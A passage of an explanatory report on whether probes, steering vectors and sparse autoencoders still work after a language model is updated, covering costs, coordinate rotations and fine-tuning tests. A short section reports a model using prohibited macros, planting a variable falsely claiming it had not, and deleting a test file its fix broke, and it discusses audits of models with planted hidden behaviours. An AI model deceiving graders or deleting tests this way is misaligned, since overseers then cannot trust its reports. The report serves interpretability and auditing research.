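# Reusing interpretability tools across successive releases of a language model

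## What are interpretability artifacts, and why do they depend on one model?

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Between input and output, it works on long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers stand for. They produce interpretability artifacts, which are trained or labelled objects, such as probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, that people use to read or change a model's internal state. Researchers build each artifact on the internals of one model. Developers update their models often, so an auditor whose tools work on one version has to check whether they still work on the next.

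### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in terms of a residual stream, a vector that each token carries through the layers. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that depends only on which token it is. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back through another matrix. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

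A single entry in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning on its own. Most tools rely on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation pointing further along that direction represents the concept more strongly. A second hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from both hypotheses in studying Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

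### Probes and steering vectors

The simplest artifact is a linear probe, which consists of a vector $\mathbf{w}$ and a number $b$. To fit a probe, researchers collect activations $\mathbf{x}$ from texts that have a property, such as being in French, and from texts that lack it. They then choose $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ so that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ is positive for the first group and negative for the second.

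A steering vector changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from contrasting pairs, such as an honest and a dishonest response. They took the difference between the pair's activations at the last token in layer 40, then added it at every token position while the model generated text. If the output changes as expected, the vector's direction has some causal role in the behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish.

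### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe or a steering vector, somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations, and people work out afterwards what each one responds to. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of non-negative numbers, one for each latent $i$:

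$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, plus a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

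The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalizes latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. It includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making $f_i$ tiny and $\mathbf{d}_i$ very long.

Other designs impose sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU zeroes any value below a threshold. *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, learns a separate threshold for each latent and directly penalizes the number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens have more active latents than others.

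The decoder directions together form the dictionary, but people often use that word for the whole SAE. People use "feature" less consistently. Templeton and colleagues use it for the entries of the SAE, while *Gemma Scope* calls an entry a "latent" and keeps "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents. The second usage is safer when asking whether an old dictionary fits a new model, because the SAE's entries and what the model represents can differ.

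In a small example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three vectors, all the constants are zero, and only the largest value is kept ($k=1$). For the activation $(2, 4)$, the encoder computes 2, 4 and $0.6\times2+0.8\times4=4.4$. Only the third latent stays on, so the decoder returns $4.4\times(0.6, 0.8)=(2.64, 3.52)$, and the squared error is $0.64^2+0.48^2=0.64$.

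In a real dictionary, a person or another language model then reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a label for it. For example, latent 31,164,353 in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. That number identifies the latent only in that dictionary, and the label is only as reliable as the match between the latent and the underlying model.

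### How researchers score a dictionary

Three measures recur. The first, $L_0$, is the average number of active latents per token (1 in the toy case). The second is variance explained. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always returning the mean activation gives 0. If the toy dictionary had an average squared error of 0.64 on activations whose average squared distance from the mean was 8, it would explain $1-0.64/8=0.92$ of the variance. The value is negative when the reconstruction is worse than always returning the mean.

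The third measure, loss recovered, tests whether the missing part matters to the model. One runs the model three times: normally, with the layer's activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, and with the activation replaced by its mean. Each run has a cross-entropy loss, the model's average penalty for poor next-token predictions. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{mean}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{mean}}-L_{\text{normal}}}$$

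With invented losses of 8.0 for the mean, 3.2 for the SAE and 3.0 for the normal run, the result is $4.8/5.0=0.96$.

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had between about 1 million and 34 million latents and explained at least 65% of the variance. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE for each of four models with around a billion parameters and got averages of 0.831 for variance explained and 0.963 for loss recovered. Both measures are worth reporting because much of what an SAE fails to reconstruct has little effect on next-token prediction but could still matter for a rare behaviour that an auditor cares about.

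### What these tools add to an audit

Sheshadri and colleagues define alignment auditing as investigating an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviours. An auditor can do much of this by sending prompts and reading replies, but the replies may leave out something the model represents internally.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, gives examples from two training episodes. In one, the instructions prohibited macros, but the model used them and defined an unused variable at the top of its script stating that it had not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader. On this episode, Anthropic ran an activation explainer, a language model trained to turn one activation into a short text. For the tokens of that variable, the explainer produced phrases such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In the other episode, the model deleted a test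 file that its fix had broken. An SAE latent for self-aware rule-breaking was active, but Anthropic found no latent for graders and suspects that the SAE's dictionary was too small to contain one.

Such readings need corroboration. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explainers of this kind produce descriptions of the input that are usually right about the theme but plainly false in their details. Anthropic also did not test whether the internal signs of grader awareness affected what the model did.

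Controlled comparisons show more modest benefits from interpretability tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models and set an AI investigator to find them. With ordinary chat access, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Success rose most, to 58.0%, when a second model wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue, a method that needs no access to the target's internals. Tools that use the internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier targets but had no average effect on another group, and SAEs helped little on any targets. *Pando* (2026) found that prompting matched or beat every internal method when models explained themselves truthfully, and that internal access helped only when the readout isolated the features behind the decision. In contrast, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports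 that audits by steering often revealed substantial bias where input-output tests showed little. The tools therefore seem useful mostly when a model's own account is missing or misleading, and even then the benefit depends on the tool.

The Mythos Preview audit also shows that the question of reuse can come up before a model is released. Anthropic trained its SAE on one snapshot from post-training, but the analyses covered a variety of early versions of the model, so some of them presumably applied the SAE to a version it was not trained on.

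### The same information in other coordinates

A probe is a list of numbers, each referring to a position in one model's activation vector. A transformer's design does not fix what those positions mean. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the algebra. If a rotation $Q$ turns the activation $\mathbf{h}$ into $\mathbf{h}Q$, and the next layer's matrix $W$ becomes $Q^{\top}W$, the next layer still computes $(\mathbf{h}Q)(Q^{\top}W)=\mathbf{h}W$.

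Suppose that model A represents each activation with two numbers. The first is positive for French and negative for English, and the second is positive for formal text and negative for casual text. A probe that reads the first number, $\mathbf{w}=(1, 0)$, detects French perfectly. Model B is model A with its coordinates rotated by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$.

| Text | Activation in A | Probe on A | Activation in B | Same probe on B |
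|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, formal | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| French, casual | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| English, formal | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 |
| English, casual | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 |

On model B the probe classifies two of the four texts correctly, which is no better than chance. Its scores are still clearly positive or negative, but they now track casual style instead of French. Model B has lost no information. If the next layer of A weights the two numbers by $(3, 1)$ and gets 7 for the first text, the next layer of B weights them by $(-1, 3)$ and also gets 7. Rotating the probe by the same 90 degrees, to $(0, 1)$, makes it classify all four texts correctly again.

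The toy dictionary fails in the same way. Its activation $(2, 4)$ becomes $(-4, 2)$, and the encoder switches on the second latent instead of the third. Anyone reading the labels would see the wrong one, with nothing to indicate the error. The squared error rises from 0.64 to 16. With an average squared distance of 8 from the mean, errors of that size would put variance explained at $-1$.

Real transformers come close to this ideal. The main complication is the normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer uses it, but *ARO* (2026) explains why a common form of it, RMSNorm, leaves the symmetry exact. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the symmetry on a 200-million-parameter model with a simplified RMSNorm. Randomly rotating every matrix barely changed the test loss of about 3.02. They also found that 20 to 60 of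 the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values, so training does not treat all coordinates alike. They suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. This preference is for the axes in general, so it can't be used to predict where a given concept will end up.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether separately trained models differ by a rotation. McCann took nine copies of Pythia-70M, a small open model, each trained from a different random start, and applied the SAE from one copy to the others. Mean variance explained ranged from 0.75 near the input down to −2.11, and it was negative at every site from the third layer on. McCann then fitted a single rotation for each pair of models on one batch of activations, which raised the same SAE's variance explained to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted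 rotations looked randomly drawn. Without the rotation, steering vectors also failed to transfer, disturbing the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from.

The recovery is less complete than it looks from those figures. After rotation, the activity of individual latents on the two models correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, up from almost zero. In a much smaller model that McCann also studied, random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98 on variance explained. A high score after rotation is therefore weak evidence that the old labels still hold. The experiment also covers only tiny models with the same architecture and training set.

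### Four kinds of update

How far an update moves the coordinates depends mostly on where its training starts and how long it runs.

The simplest forms of compression involve no further training. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Both add noise to the activations but leave the coordinates unchanged. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran an unchanged SAE on rounded versions of Gemma-2-2B and counted a latent as surviving if its activity correlated above 0.9 with the original. Of the active latents, 99.1% survived at 8 bits, 51.3% at 6 bits, and 12.4% at 4 bits. At 6 bits, even the latents that failed had correlations of at least 0.5. Output quality was a poor guide to this damage, since at 7 bits the model predicted text slightly better than the original even though 18.7% of latents had degraded.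 Duan used the simplest rounding method, and more careful ones would probably do less damage.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion about pruning in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They removed half the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and found that the original SAE performed only slightly worse than one trained on the pruned model. However, they mainly measured reconstruction and benchmark performance, whereas Duan tracked individual latents. A dictionary can reconstruct the whole activation fairly well even when many of its latents have become less distinct.

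Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small, selected dataset, for instance to make it follow instructions. The weights start from their old values and the later layers already use the old directions, so a short run should change those directions little. Dictionaries often carry over from a base model to its chat version. McCann attributes this to a small rotation between the two models but has not measured one.

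In continued pretraining, the developer resumes training the old model on broad text at scale, often with newer data. The run is long enough for directions to drift and new features to form. The closest evidence comes from two checkpoints of a single Pythia-70M run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. McCann found that an SAE's variance explained fell from 0.907 on its own checkpoint to −0.86 on the other, and that a fitted rotation raised it only to 0.73. That rotation was about half as far from no rotation as a random one would be. This pair of checkpoints probably overstates the usual drift, because the model was only 2% of the way through its training at step 3,000. In McCann's smaller model, the SAE from the earlier of two checkpoints in the second half of a run still explained 0.90 to 0.95 of the variance on the later one without correction.

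A new pretraining run starts from random weights, so its coordinates have no fixed relation to those of the previous model. This was true of the nine Pythia copies, even though they had the same shape. A new generation of a commercial model may also split text into tokens differently or change the width of the residual stream, and an SAE built for 512-dimensional activations cannot process 1,024-dimensional ones.

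## What does it cost to build these tools for one model?

When a new pretraining run makes an old dictionary unusable, researchers can build another. The cost has five parts: collecting activations, training dictionaries on them, describing the latents, checking the descriptions, and gathering labelled examples for probes. Most published figures cover the first two, where the cost is mainly hardware. The other three depend more on human judgement, and researchers rarely report their cost.

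### Collecting and storing activations

To collect activations, researchers run the model over a large body of text and save the vectors at the chosen layer. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, counting only the parameters the model uses on that token. Many large models use only some of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters but uses 32 billion on each token, according to AIwire's *China's Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025). Running it over 3 billion tokens therefore takes about $2\times(32\times10^9)\times(3\times10^9)\approx1.9\times10^{20}$ operations. All one trillion parameters still have to fit in memory, so even a short run needs several GPUs.

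The interpretability company Goodfire made a run of this size on a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking. Its February 2026 post, *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, gives the best public figures for a model this large. One eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes could finish in six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. A simpler method on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. To reach the higher speed, Goodfire's engineers modified an inference server, a program that runs a model efficiently for many requests at once. Their version copies activations out without delaying the model and records which token each one belongs to.

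Collecting activations from a model's own answers takes more computing time than collecting them from existing text, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but writes them one at a time. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used such answers for the chat versions in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. They first had the models answer prompts from public datasets.

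The space needed to store activations is the number of tokens, times the length of the activation vector, times the bytes per number, times the number of places in the model where activations are collected. Goodfire's compressed files for one layer took about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. The *Gemma Scope* team needed about 100 tebibytes to store activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, or roughly 14 kilobytes per token. This smaller model took more space per token partly because the team stored uncompressed 32-bit numbers. Storage per layer also grows only with the width of the residual stream, which increases much more slowly than the parameter count.

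The number of places where activations are recorded matters more. Storing activations from three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models took about 17 pebibytes. The team calculated that keeping these files for 10 to 100 days was still typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Researchers who know all their training settings in advance can skip most of the storage and train on activations as the model produces them.

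### Training the dictionaries

A dictionary with $M$ latents, for activations of length $d$, has about $2dM$ parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dictionary for Llama-3-8B with $d=4{,}096$ and $M=131{,}072$, which has about a billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens.

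Training one dictionary for a small model is cheap. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 12 hours on one H100 GPU for each dictionary trained on 1.5 billion tokens. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 7.9 hours on one A800 for only 100 million tokens from a one-billion-parameter model, using a method that needs an extra backward pass. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours for a dictionary for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for one for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both dictionaries used the same text and expansion factor (the ratio of latents to activation length). GPU-hours at this scale seem to depend as much on the set-up as on the model.

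Training a sparse autoencoder may not require many tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-8B, loss recovered was 0.984 with 5 million training tokens and 0.989 with 500 million.

The cost rises when researchers want dictionaries for every layer at several widths and sparsity levels. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes a typical set of 36 dictionaries per model, one for each combination of six layers and six sparsity settings. Each dictionary takes up about half a gigabyte, far less than the activations used to train it.

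*Gemma Scope* remains the best-documented large suite. Its main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents between them, or more than 2,000 dictionaries if the different sparsity levels are counted. The team trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. They used over 20% as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 15% as much as it took to train Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024).

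Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters. The suite covers five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four selected layers per model also have dictionaries with up to a million.

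Some of the extra work came from tools that span several layers. A latent in these tools can help reconstruct many layers, and it needs a separate decoder direction for each. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of parameters therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the compute in a straightforward implementation. They used code that skips inactive latents to make compute grow roughly linearly, but they still had to spread the parameters over many devices. Their paper doesn't give the total compute.

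Other developers disclose less. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models with two sets of dictionaries each. Based on the team's listed layer counts and widths, that is 544 dictionaries with about 37 million latents in total. The team's account of the training gives no token counts, GPU-hours or storage. Goodfire trained a dictionary on its Kimi activations but did not publish the cost of that step or of any labelling. It had also released two dictionaries for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, which Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes as the first at that scale.

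### How complete a dictionary should be

All these figures are for dictionaries that cover only part of what a model represents. Templeton and colleagues studied only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough when asked, but in their largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Around 12 million of that dictionary's 34 million latents were in use. The other 65% or so were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

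Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it came up in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. If each concept must also appear some fixed number of times in the dictionary's training text, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so a dictionary ten times as large would need about a hundred times as much compute. This is awkward for auditors, because the behaviours they look for may be rare. However, a combination of broader latents can sometimes pick out a concept that has no latent of its own.

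In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), OpenAI researchers found similarly slow gains from extra compute when they trained dictionaries on GPT-4. Their fitted curve for reconstruction error falls towards a floor of 0.09, and ten times more compute removes only about 18% of the error above that floor.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They thought that finding every feature in all layers would take much more compute than training the model had. Methods for training dictionaries have since improved in some respects. The Qwen team, for example, reports almost no dead latents, though its widest dictionaries have only about 131,000 latents. Nobody has shown that finding every feature now takes a practical amount of compute.

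### Describing and checking the latents

The work of labelling latents depends on their number and hardly at all on the size of the model under study. If a language model read 2,000 tokens of example text to describe each latent, the 30 million latents of *Gemma Scope* would require 60 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as its team used to train any one dictionary. Labelling them by hand would be impractical, because at one minute per latent it would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person.

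However, an auditor does not need every description. Templeton and colleagues had far too many latents to inspect them all, so they looked for relevant ones by checking which became active on selected prompts. Describing only those takes much less work, but the auditor has to think of the right prompts.

Software can also do some of the checking. McDougall and colleagues gave a language model a latent's description and a shuffled set of passages, and had it predict which passages activated the latent. Running standard benchmarks also takes little compute or money. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports running six evaluations five times each on four dictionaries, which took about 40 H100-hours and $30 in fees for a commercial language model. One pass through all six took about two GPU-hours per dictionary, compared with 12 to train it.

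Benchmarks like these give a general score and can't establish that a particular label is reliable. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate around a thousand activations for each of a few latents, then checked some of the ratings by hand. This tests whether the concept is present when the latent is active. They found it harder to test whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, because it is difficult to produce an unbiased sample of text about an abstract concept. An auditor who is reassured by an inactive "deception" latent is assuming that it would be active if deception were present.

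Human checks are therefore small. Ghilardi and colleagues, for example, had annotators judge 32 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary. More annotators would help only up to a point, because researchers do not agree on what makes a dictionary good. McDougall and colleagues called this question unsettled in 2025, in the same words the first *Gemma Scope* team had used a year earlier.

### Labelled data for probes

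Probes need far less computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours in total, mostly to train transcoders (relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input) and to save activations for probes. Fitting the probes afterwards took several thousand CPU-hours and no GPU time.

Most of the effort goes into collecting examples. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atlas-Alignment* that supervised methods usually rely on curated datasets. Examples are easy to find for a simple property such as language. For deception, someone has to write or collect honest and dishonest texts that do not also differ in length, topic or tone, because the probe may otherwise learn one of those differences instead.

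Labelled texts have an advantage over labelled latents because they are not tied to one model. A French passage is French whichever model processes it, so the auditor can run the same passages through the next model and fit a new probe. But when the label concerns the model's own conduct, such as whether it lied in a given conversation, the auditor has to collect new examples.

| Part of the work | What drives the cost | Human work |
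|---|---|---|
| Collecting activations | Active parameters × tokens | Engineering, mostly once |
| Storing activations | Tokens × activation length × places in the model | Little |
| Training dictionaries | Activation length × latents × tokens, for each dictionary | Choosing settings |
| Describing latents | Number of latents described | Little, if a language model writes the labels |
| Checking descriptions | Number of latents an auditor relies on | Substantial |
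| Labelled data for probes | Number and subtlety of the properties | Substantial, but often reusable |

### The pace of new versions

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on 4 March 2024. Templeton and colleagues published results from their dictionaries 11 weeks later, while the model was still in production. Google DeepMind released its two suites almost 17 months apart, in July 2024 and December 2025. Moonshot released base and chat versions of Kimi K2 in July 2025, and by February 2026 Goodfire was already working on a third version, the Thinking model.

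Publication dates overstate the delay for a developer's own staff, who can start building tools before a model is released. They also understate how many versions need tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, from May 2026, describes findings on two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the activation explainers helped researchers trace this to particular training data. As in the Mythos Preview audit, the tools had to fit a pre-release version.

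Variants of a model add to the work too. The Qwen team trained its dictionaries on base models in six of seven cases, although most people use the chat versions. A separate group then trained its own dictionaries for three Qwen3 chat models, as it explains in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

A team can easily collect activations for a new snapshot every month. Repeating Goodfire's run monthly would take 5,760 GPU-hours a year, or three days on its 80 GPUs. Checking is harder to speed up. If a team needs several weeks to find the relevant latents and test their labels, a new snapshot may replace the model before the team has finished.

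### The "transparency tax"

Puri and colleagues argue that interpretability carries a "transparency tax" that grows with each new model. Every layer of every model needs its own dictionary, descriptions and validation, which typically means processing billions of tokens before anyone learns anything. They conclude that explaining every variant from scratch is often infeasible. Ognev and colleagues raise a similar concern and add that analyses built on the old latents also have to be redone. Both groups offer ways to reuse one labelled dictionary across models. Puri and colleagues estimate that theirs cuts the cost of interpreting a new model by one to two orders of magnitude.

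The obvious objection is that tools cost very little compared with the models they are for. OpenAI's figures support it. The compute scale in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* runs from about a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-4's pretraining took. Collecting activations is cheap by the same standard. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, against two for running it. If a model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens (an assumed round number), running it over another 3 billion costs

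$$\frac{2\times 3\times10^{9}}{6\times 15\times10^{12}}\approx\frac{1}{15{,}000}$$

of the pretraining compute. The number of parameters cancels out, so the fraction is the same for a small model and a large one.

Covering every layer takes more compute, but the total can still be a small share of the model's pretraining compute. One of the Qwen team's two sets for Qwen3-8B has 36 dictionaries with about 0.54 billion parameters each, or 19 billion in total, which is 2.4 times as many as the model has. If each dictionary were trained on 8 billion tokens, and a model of that shape had been pretrained on 15 trillion, training the set would take $2.4\times8/15{,}000$, or about 0.13%, of the pretraining compute. *Gemma Scope* reached 15% of a model's training compute because the team built more than 2,000 dictionaries for three models, and the 15% compares that total with the training compute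 of a single small model.

The tax argument therefore looks weak as a claim about a developer's computing budget, at least for dictionaries of the present size. It becomes much stronger if the aim is to find every feature, because Templeton and colleagues estimate that this would take more compute than training the model.

The comparison with pretraining is also somewhat unfair to Puri and colleagues, who are concerned with the compute needed for each new variant. A developer pretrains a model once and may then fine-tune it many times. Running a model over 3 billion tokens takes as much compute as fine-tuning it on 1 billion, so for a short fine-tuning run, a new dictionary could take more compute than the update that made it necessary. This is less likely for long reinforcement learning runs, because the model has to generate large amounts of text during training.

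A few hundred GPU-hours are trivial for a company that trains frontier models, but a university group or a small auditing firm may have to choose which layers and versions to cover. These groups also can't fully reproduce the developers' tools, because, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* shows in its comparison, the two Gemma suites and Qwen-Scope were all trained on proprietary text.

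The objection is weakest when applied to the work of checking labels. A larger computing budget allows more latents and more automatic descriptions, but someone still has to confirm that the labels are accurate for the few latents an audit relies on, and has to do so again whenever the dictionary is replaced.

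## Does a dictionary still work after the model is fine-tuned?

In most published tests on fine-tuned models, a dictionary trained before fine-tuning reconstructs the new model's activations nearly as well as one trained on those activations. Individual latents transfer less reliably, and on at least one model the old dictionary stopped working altogether.

### The first tests on chat models

In 2024, researchers tested frozen reuse on three pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat model that the developer had fine-tuned from the base model to follow instructions. The base models were Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B. The researchers applied the SAE from one model in a pair to the other. The SAEs had been trained on general text at a middle layer of the residual stream.

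For Mistral, the researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 131,000 latents at layer 16. When the chat model's activations were replaced with reconstructions from the base model's SAE, it predicted text almost as well as it did with its own SAE, although the base SAE used more latents per token. Results on Qwen were similar. The researchers also had the Mistral chat model answer about 50 instructions. Both SAEs reconstructed these answers less accurately than general text, but the base SAE still performed much like the chat SAE.

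These scores leave out tokens with unusually long activation vectors, which make up less than 1% of the total. An SAE trained on one model of a pair failed to reconstruct these vectors on the other. In the Mistral chat model, nearly all of them belonged to newlines or to the marker that opens a text. The errors spread to later tokens when the model ran on reconstructions, so the researchers excluded these positions from most of their tests. An auditor may not be able to exclude them, because chat formats often put a newline just before the model's answer, which is a natural place to look for what the model is about to do.

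On Gemma 2B, the base SAE did not work on the chat model even with those tokens removed. The researchers attributed this to the two models' weights, which differ far more than is usual for a base model and its chat version.

The problem with the long activations took little training to fix. The researchers continued training the Mistral base SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. The adapted SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it used fewer latents per token. They got this result on their first attempt, without tuning the settings. They did not check whether the adapted latents were as easy to interpret as those of the SAE trained from scratch, and one repair does not show how well a dictionary would work after a series of updates.

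### How far an update moves the activations

A second 2024 project studied models fine-tuned for narrower purposes: a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics and a version of the first-generation Gemma 2B trained on Python code. The researchers used existing SAEs for layer 8 of Mistral and layer 6 of Gemma, and ran the same 256,000 tokens of general text through the original and fine-tuned models. They also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

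| Measure (old model → new model) | Mistral, mathematics | Gemma, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of old and new activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Active latents per token | 83 → 90 | 54 → 85 |
| Variance explained | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Prediction loss added by the SAE | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Latents that never became active | 0.8% → 0.6% | 48.1% → 0.1% |
| Average correlation of a latent's activity on old and new | 0.958 | 0.39 |

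On the Python model, the squared reconstruction error was more than 11 times the variance of the activations. Nearly 8,000 latents that had been inactive on the old model became active, most of them weakly. Anyone using this dictionary would have seen many active latents that meant very little. About a tenth of the ordinary latents kept a correlation above 0.8, but the researchers were unsure whether that was more than noise.

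The Python model started from the Gemma chat model, on which the base SAE had already failed, so the Python training does not explain all of this. On the mathematics model, which is the cleaner test of a narrow fine-tune, the dictionary lost some accuracy but remained usable.

Compression is useful for studying the size of a change because researchers can choose how much to alter. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied the official Gemma dictionaries to models pruned in two ways. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers how large the input to each weight usually is. With half the weights removed from Gemma 2 2B, variance explained fell from 0.733 to 0.467 under magnitude pruning but only to 0.627 under Wanda. With 30% removed, it was 0.631 under magnitude pruning and 0.717 under Wanda. Both methods removed the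 same number of weights at each level, so variance explained seems to depend on how far the activations move.

The dictionary did better in Gupte and colleagues' experiment, which also used Wanda to remove half the weights. At layer 12, the original SAE explained 0.867 of the variance in the pruned model's residual stream, against 0.883 for an SAE trained on that model. The two groups' figures are hard to reconcile because they studied the same layer of the same model, but Borobia and colleagues' set-up probably lowered all their scores. Their dictionary was already weaker before any pruning, and they report an anomalously high prediction error for the unpruned Gemma 2. Gupte and colleagues found a larger gap for the output of a layer's MLP (the part that processes one token at a time), where the original SAE explained 0.631 of the variance and the new one 0.750.

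When Duan rounded Gemma-2-2B's weights to 6 bits, 92% of latents survived in the quarter with the highest peak activations, but only 5% survived in the quarter with the lowest. A plausible reason is that rounding adds noise to every activation, and noise obscures weak signals more easily. Magnitude pruning damaged largely the same latents. An auditor could therefore use the original model alone to estimate which labels are at risk, at least for these crude forms of compression.

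Borobia and colleagues report that rarely active latents survived pruning much better than frequent ones, which would help auditors looking for rare behaviours, but the result may reflect how the dictionaries were trained. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% of weights removed by magnitude, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, against 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Survival was measured by matching the directions of two dictionaries, one trained on each model. Both seem to have started from the same random seed, and dictionaries trained on a single model from different seeds had fewer than 4% of their latents in common. A rarely active latent gets few training updates, so it may have matched only because it had barely moved from its starting direction. Duan kept one dictionary fixed and found only that rare latents were no more fragile than others with similar activation strengths.

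### Unfamiliar data

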